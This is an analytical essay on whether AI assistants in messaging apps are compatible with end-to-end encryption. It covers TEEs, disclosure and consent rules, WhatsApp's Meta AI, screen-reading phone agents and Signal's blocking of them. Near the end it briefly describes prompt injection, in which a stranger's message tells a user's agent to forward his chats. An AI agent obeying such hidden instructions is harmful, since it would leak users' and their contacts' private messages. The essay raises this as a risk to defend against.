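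Critics start from messaging apps instead. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast TEEs with the mathematical guarantees of E2EE in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of systems that rely on TEEs shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. The post also favors keeping any AI in a chat on the user's device.

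How well a TEE protects messages depends largely on the adversary. It is a serious obstacle to a remote hacker or a curious employee with an administrator's password, but a weaker one to Meta, which has physical access to the servers and writes the code. Attestation and public logs would make it hard for Meta to change that code unnoticed, even under a government order, but they would not necessarily reveal a device attached to a server's memory.

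Defenders reasonably reply that WhatsApp's users already have to trust Meta's app, and that if Meta wanted to read their messages, it could change the app more easily than attack its own servers. But the app runs on phones all over the world, so independent experts can take it apart and look for such a change, while hardly anyone outside Meta can inspect the machines in its data centers.

The two sides also compare TEEs with different things. Someone who would otherwise confide in an ordinary chatbot gains a great deal from Confer or Incognito Chat, so dismissing them for falling short of E2EE would be a mistake. But in Bob's group chat, Alice's messages would never have gone to a server in readable form without the summary tool, so even a very good TEE gives her less protection than she had.

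## What providers must disclose and who must consent

Recommendations 3 and 4 cover what a company has to tell its users, and whose permission it needs, if it offers an AI feature that fails the test for processing.

Under Recommendation 3, a messaging provider should not make unqualified claims to offer E2EE if, by default, a third party uses E2EE content from any conversation. Knodel and colleagues treat a claim as unqualified if it has no caveats or has them only in fine print. For example, a home page that promises E2EE for all messages makes an unqualified claim even if an asterisk leads to a footnote about AI features. The authors want the warning where people will see it, such as in advertising and on the app's own screens. Because many E2EE apps don't ask for an email address, companies should also announce changes inside the app.

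Because the wording depends on the default, a company whose cloud assistant stays off until users turn it on could apparently keep advertising E2EE without qualification. But Knodel and co-authors also write that apps in the third, fourth and fifth of their categories must qualify their claims, and an app with such an assistant falls in the third category even when the assistant is off by default. The stricter reading makes more sense because once Bob turns the assistant on, it can expose messages from Alice, who may have seen only the advertisement.

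### The Zoom case

In the United States, Recommendation 3 rests on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. In 2020, scrutiny of Zoom revealed that some of its video calls lacked the "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" it had advertised. Zoom settled with the FTC, agreeing to set up a security program and stop misrepresenting its encryption.

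In two smaller cases, a dental software company advertised encryption that fell short of industry standards, and a mortgage company said it encrypted customers' data but did so only until the data arrived. From the three cases, Knodel and colleagues conclude that an app marketed as E2EE must use it the whole time it is processing the relevant data, have it on by default and meet industry standards.

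The mortgage case is the closest to an AI assistant, which also receives data in readable form after it has traveled encrypted. But none of the cases involved AI, and Zoom and the mortgage company settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims against them. The FTC also chooses which cases to pursue. State attorneys general have similar powers, and Knodel and her co-authors expected them to matter more during the second Trump administration.

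Contract law would help users much less. Courts generally uphold broad terms of service, so companies have reason to promise little in them. WhatsApp's privacy policy said only that E2EE was "offered", which is less than its marketing promised or the app provided.

### "Personal messages" in WhatsApp

In a WhatsApp chat with other people, Meta receives messages that mention "@Meta AI" and explicit replies to those messages. When a user types "@", the app lists Meta AI above the people in the chat, as if it were another member.

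In November 2024, WhatsApp told first-time users of Meta AI that "personal messages are never sent to Meta". Meta presumably meant messages between people. But WhatsApp also said in many places that text messages were E2EE, and a question to Meta AI in a family group is a text message, so a user could reasonably conclude that the question was private. Knodel and colleagues think an adequate notice would say outright that messages in the conversation are not encrypted and go to Meta, and that users should not include sensitive information. Because of this ambiguity, Knodel and colleagues also apply their recommendations to one-to-one chats with Meta AI, which would otherwise count as a standalone tool.

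WhatsApp has since made those chats look more like chats with people. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes a test version that puts separate Meta AI conversations in the chat list, each with a name and photo the user chooses. Incognito Chat adds another kind of conversation, protected by hardware. A single notice about "personal messages" can't explain all of these. WhatsApp also showed its earlier notice only the first time somebody used the assistant.

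### Does WhatsApp belong in the second category?

An incompatible assistant moves an app down the paper's categories. How far the app moves depends on whether users can turn the assistant off everywhere, only in particular chats, or not at all.

WhatsApp seems to have no switch that turns Meta AI off for the whole app. Medina (2026), in *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, reports that users can't remove Meta AI, though they can delete their chats with it and what they told it. A setting for individual chats, Advanced Chat Privacy, is meant to keep their messages out of AI features. Legouge (2026), in *WhatsApp : non, vous n’avez pas besoin d’activer cette option avant samedi*, debunks a rumor that Meta AI reads every chat unless this setting is on, but confirms that the setting is real. The paper's rule puts WhatsApp in the fourth category if the setting blocks "@Meta AI" and in the fifth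 if it doesn't, but Knodel and colleagues put it in the second.

They could respond that Bob addresses his question to Meta AI, so Meta is a recipient, not a third party. That is true of Bob's question but not of every reply to it. If Alice answers "Don't mention the surgery", she may be writing only to Bob, yet her reply also goes to Meta. They could also call "@Meta AI" a caveat feature, since it receives only a few messages, but an app in the second category must let each user switch off every caveat feature, and WhatsApp doesn't.

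So the placement doesn't fit the paper's own rule, but the rule is partly at fault. It depends on whether users can turn the assistant off and doesn't account for how much content the assistant receives. "No E2EE" would be an odd label for an app that still encrypts nearly all its messages, and it would rank WhatsApp below Telegram, where E2EE is off by default.

WhatsApp may be changing this. *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (The News International, 2026) collects complaints from September that "@Meta AI" no longer worked in group chats, which WhatsApp had not confirmed. *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* (Mendes, 2026) reports that later that month WhatsApp added restrictions on Meta AI to its parental controls for teenagers' accounts. If WhatsApp can restrict the assistant for teenagers, it could probably let adults turn it off too.

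### Asking for consent

Under Recommendation 4, AI assistants in E2EE systems should generally stay off until the user turns them on. Agreeing to use a messaging app doesn't count as agreeing to its AI features. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) calls for a separate opt-in for each feature, with a notice explaining what the feature does, and asks regulators to consider requiring this.

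Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it. Knodel and colleagues cite Meta's opt-out form for AI training in Brazil, which took eight steps to reach, as an example of what to avoid. Where possible, users should be able to refuse training and still use the AI feature. Companies should also ask for consent again after a reasonable time, because people and products change.

Some consequences of consent are permanent. If Bob allows training in January and changes his mind in June, the company can stop using his new messages, but it can't practically remove the previous five months of messages from a trained model. The company should tell him this clearly. Training a shared model on Bob's chats, which Recommendation 1 rules out, is incompatible with E2EE even if he consents. At most, he can agree to give up E2EE's protection for himself.

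"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" makes a strong case that consent often fails. Few people read privacy policies, and reading the policies for every app a person uses would take hundreds of hours a year. People who do read them often can't judge the risks, and even developers don't fully understand how training on personal data affects privacy. Competing services often have similar terms. American courts often treat continued use of an app as consent, even if the user never clicked "I agree".

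Knodel and colleagues rely on consent despite its problems because it is the main legal tool for giving users control. In slides for a talk, they list the problems and then write, "but consent is legally valid!"

The paper's advice may also worsen a problem it describes, "consent fatigue", in which people pay less attention to each request as requests multiply. Separate opt-ins with regular renewals would mean more requests. This makes the default the most valuable part of Recommendation 4, because if Bob ignores every banner, the assistant stays off and his messages stay encrypted.

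### European law

European law is stricter with companies, but it doesn't always require consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. A company can rely instead on its "legitimate interests", provided that users' fundamental rights don't outweigh them. Meta used this ground in Britain, which kept its own copy of the GDPR, to train AI on adults' public posts.

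The ePrivacy Directive also protects private messages. It generally prohibits intercepting communications or reading information stored on a user's device without consent. Knodel and colleagues say it is not completely clear whether the directive covers services such as WhatsApp. It probably does, since the EU passed a temporary exemption from it so that companies could scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. As of the paper's March 2025 revision, regulators had questioned AI training on public posts, but no regulator or court had addressed AI processing of E2EE messages.

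### When Bob says yes for Alice

Suppose Bob reads a clear notice and turns on a cloud assistant that summarizes his group chats. He has given informed consent, but the assistant also reads messages from Alice, who has not agreed to this. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, gives the example of an Uncle Dieter who exposes every relative's messages by having an AI summarize the family chat.

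This is much more likely in large groups. If one person in ten uses such an assistant, and people decide independently, the chance that at least one member of a ten-person group uses one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In a group of thirty, it is about 96%.

Knodel and colleagues say that companies must consider group consent, but they don't explain how to obtain it. They note that the law treats consent as an individual's permission, and that one person generally can't consent for another. They also discuss scholars' argument that individual permissions mean little when data belongs to a group.

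An app could require every member of a group chat to agree before anyone uses an AI assistant there, but then one person who never opens the notice could block the feature, and members would have to decide again whenever somebody joined. People might also agree just to avoid annoying their friends. The app could instead let Bob use the assistant but leave out messages from members who hadn't agreed, such as Alice. His summaries would then be incomplete, and other members' replies might still reveal what she had said. Alerting Alice that Bob's assistant is on would at least let her choose what to write next, though it wouldn't protect messages she had already sent.

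Knodel and Fábrega advise people to talk to their contacts and make sure nobody is inviting bots into sensitive conversations. That might work among close friends, but it is hard in a group of thirty. Recommendation 2 offers a better solution. If Bob's phone generates the summary locally, no third party receives Alice's messages, so Bob no longer needs to consent on her behalf.

### Agents that read the screen

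Recommendations 3 and 4 mainly address companies that offer AI in messaging apps. But an AI agent, which acts for a user across apps, can read a chat even if the messaging company has added no AI. If Apple or Google builds the agent into a phone, the phone's settings control the agent's access to messages, and the messaging company has no opportunity to ask for consent.

Those settings can change without users noticing. In July 2025, Google gave its assistant Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default, and many people learned of this only from an email, according to CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*. Alice has even less chance of noticing, because an agent on Bob's phone can read her messages without her phone showing any sign of it.

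Signal responded in November 2026 by restricting these agents. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), explains in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that agents in the operating system scan the screen, and that what they capture may then go to a local database or a remote server outside Signal's control. Signal had already blocked in 2025 Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots.

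On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots of its chats by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). On Android, Signal waits until it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, then blocks all screenshots until the user allows them again. It doesn't block them by default there because screenshots on many Android phones would fail without any message, which would confuse users (*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, 2026).

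The block has several gaps:

- Agents may still be able to read message files stored on the device.
- Signal can't detect every assistant on every Android phone.
- Macs have no equivalent protection, because Signal has found no reliable way to stop screenshots there. Users can instead add Signal to Apple's list of apps that Siri may not read.
- Gemini has no such list, so its users can turn off automatic screen reading only for all apps at once.
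- Alice's settings do nothing on Bob's phone. If he turns the protection off, he exposes her messages too.

The block also causes problems, since people sometimes need screenshots. Signal acknowledged when it introduced the Windows version that some screen readers and magnifiers for visually impaired people might not work properly. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to let developers exclude their apps from AI access without such compromises, and to document how their agents work, which Signal spent months investigating for itself. She also worries about agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, which can access apps through permissions designed for accessibility tools.

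Some people choose to give an agent access to their messages. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT on a Mac read, summarize, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app, with or without the user approving each one. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* relays OpenAI's statement that message content stays on the user's computer and is not saved on the company's servers. However, messages can be sent to a server without being saved there. If a model on OpenAI's servers writes the summary, it has to receive the messages, which would fail Recommendation 2.

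It is hard to say whose promise the plug-in breaks. Bob chose to connect it, much as he might paste a message into ChatGPT, and OpenAI never promised Alice anything. Apple promised E2EE, but it was unclear whether Apple had any part in the plug-in. The paper's reply to the pasting objection relies on the messaging company's promise, so it has little force here. The paper's other point still applies, because once Bob connects the plug-in, the agent can routinely read new messages.

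Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that Copilot could do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. Whittaker replied that an agent with that much access "would constitute a kind of a backdoor" in Signal, as The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports. Bob grants this access knowingly, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, but the effect on Alice is much the same. The access also gives attackers a new way in, and Whittaker expects them to begin with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. For instance, a stranger's message might tell Bob's agent to forward his chats.

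Whittaker also goes further than the paper, which treats AI on the user's own device as fully compatible with E2EE. Signal's block applies even if the agent keeps everything on the phone. The block makes sense because an agent's database on Bob's phone might preserve a message long after the time Alice set for it to disappear, and anyone who got into the phone could search that database.

### Who else may ask?

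Governments have long wanted access to encrypted messages. Recent proposals would leave the encryption in place and examine messages on the phone, or compute on them in the cloud without decrypting them. Knodel and colleagues compare these proposals to AI assistants, since both add a way to reach content that would otherwise be inaccessible. A method built to help users could also be used to track them. They mention Apple's encrypted backups, a convenience for users that the British government reportedly ordered Apple to open in early 2025.

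The comparison is a little unfair to an assistant on Bob's phone, because the assistant reports to Bob, while a scanner reports to somebody else. But a more pessimistic argument is that this difference may not last. An agent that can search Bob's messages and answer his questions about them could do the same for the police. Running it on his phone or in a TEE doesn't settle who may give it instructions. A government could require it to report whether Bob had written anything illegal, and say that his privacy was intact because no officer had read his chats. Scanning proposals have stalled partly because systems that can judge private messages securely are hard to build, and companies are now building capable agents for their own reasons.

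This is a prediction about politics, and not all events have supported it. In April 2026, the European Parliament voted to let the exemption for voluntary scanning expire, according to The Next Web. A government could also demand scanning software for phones that have no AI agent. Still, a company that has already put a capable agent on every phone would find it harder to argue that it can't comply.

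Under the paper's definitions, such an order would break E2EE, because even a yes-or-no answer about Bob's messages is a derivative of them, and the police are a third party. An agent on Bob's phone is therefore compatible with E2EE only as long as nobody else can question it.
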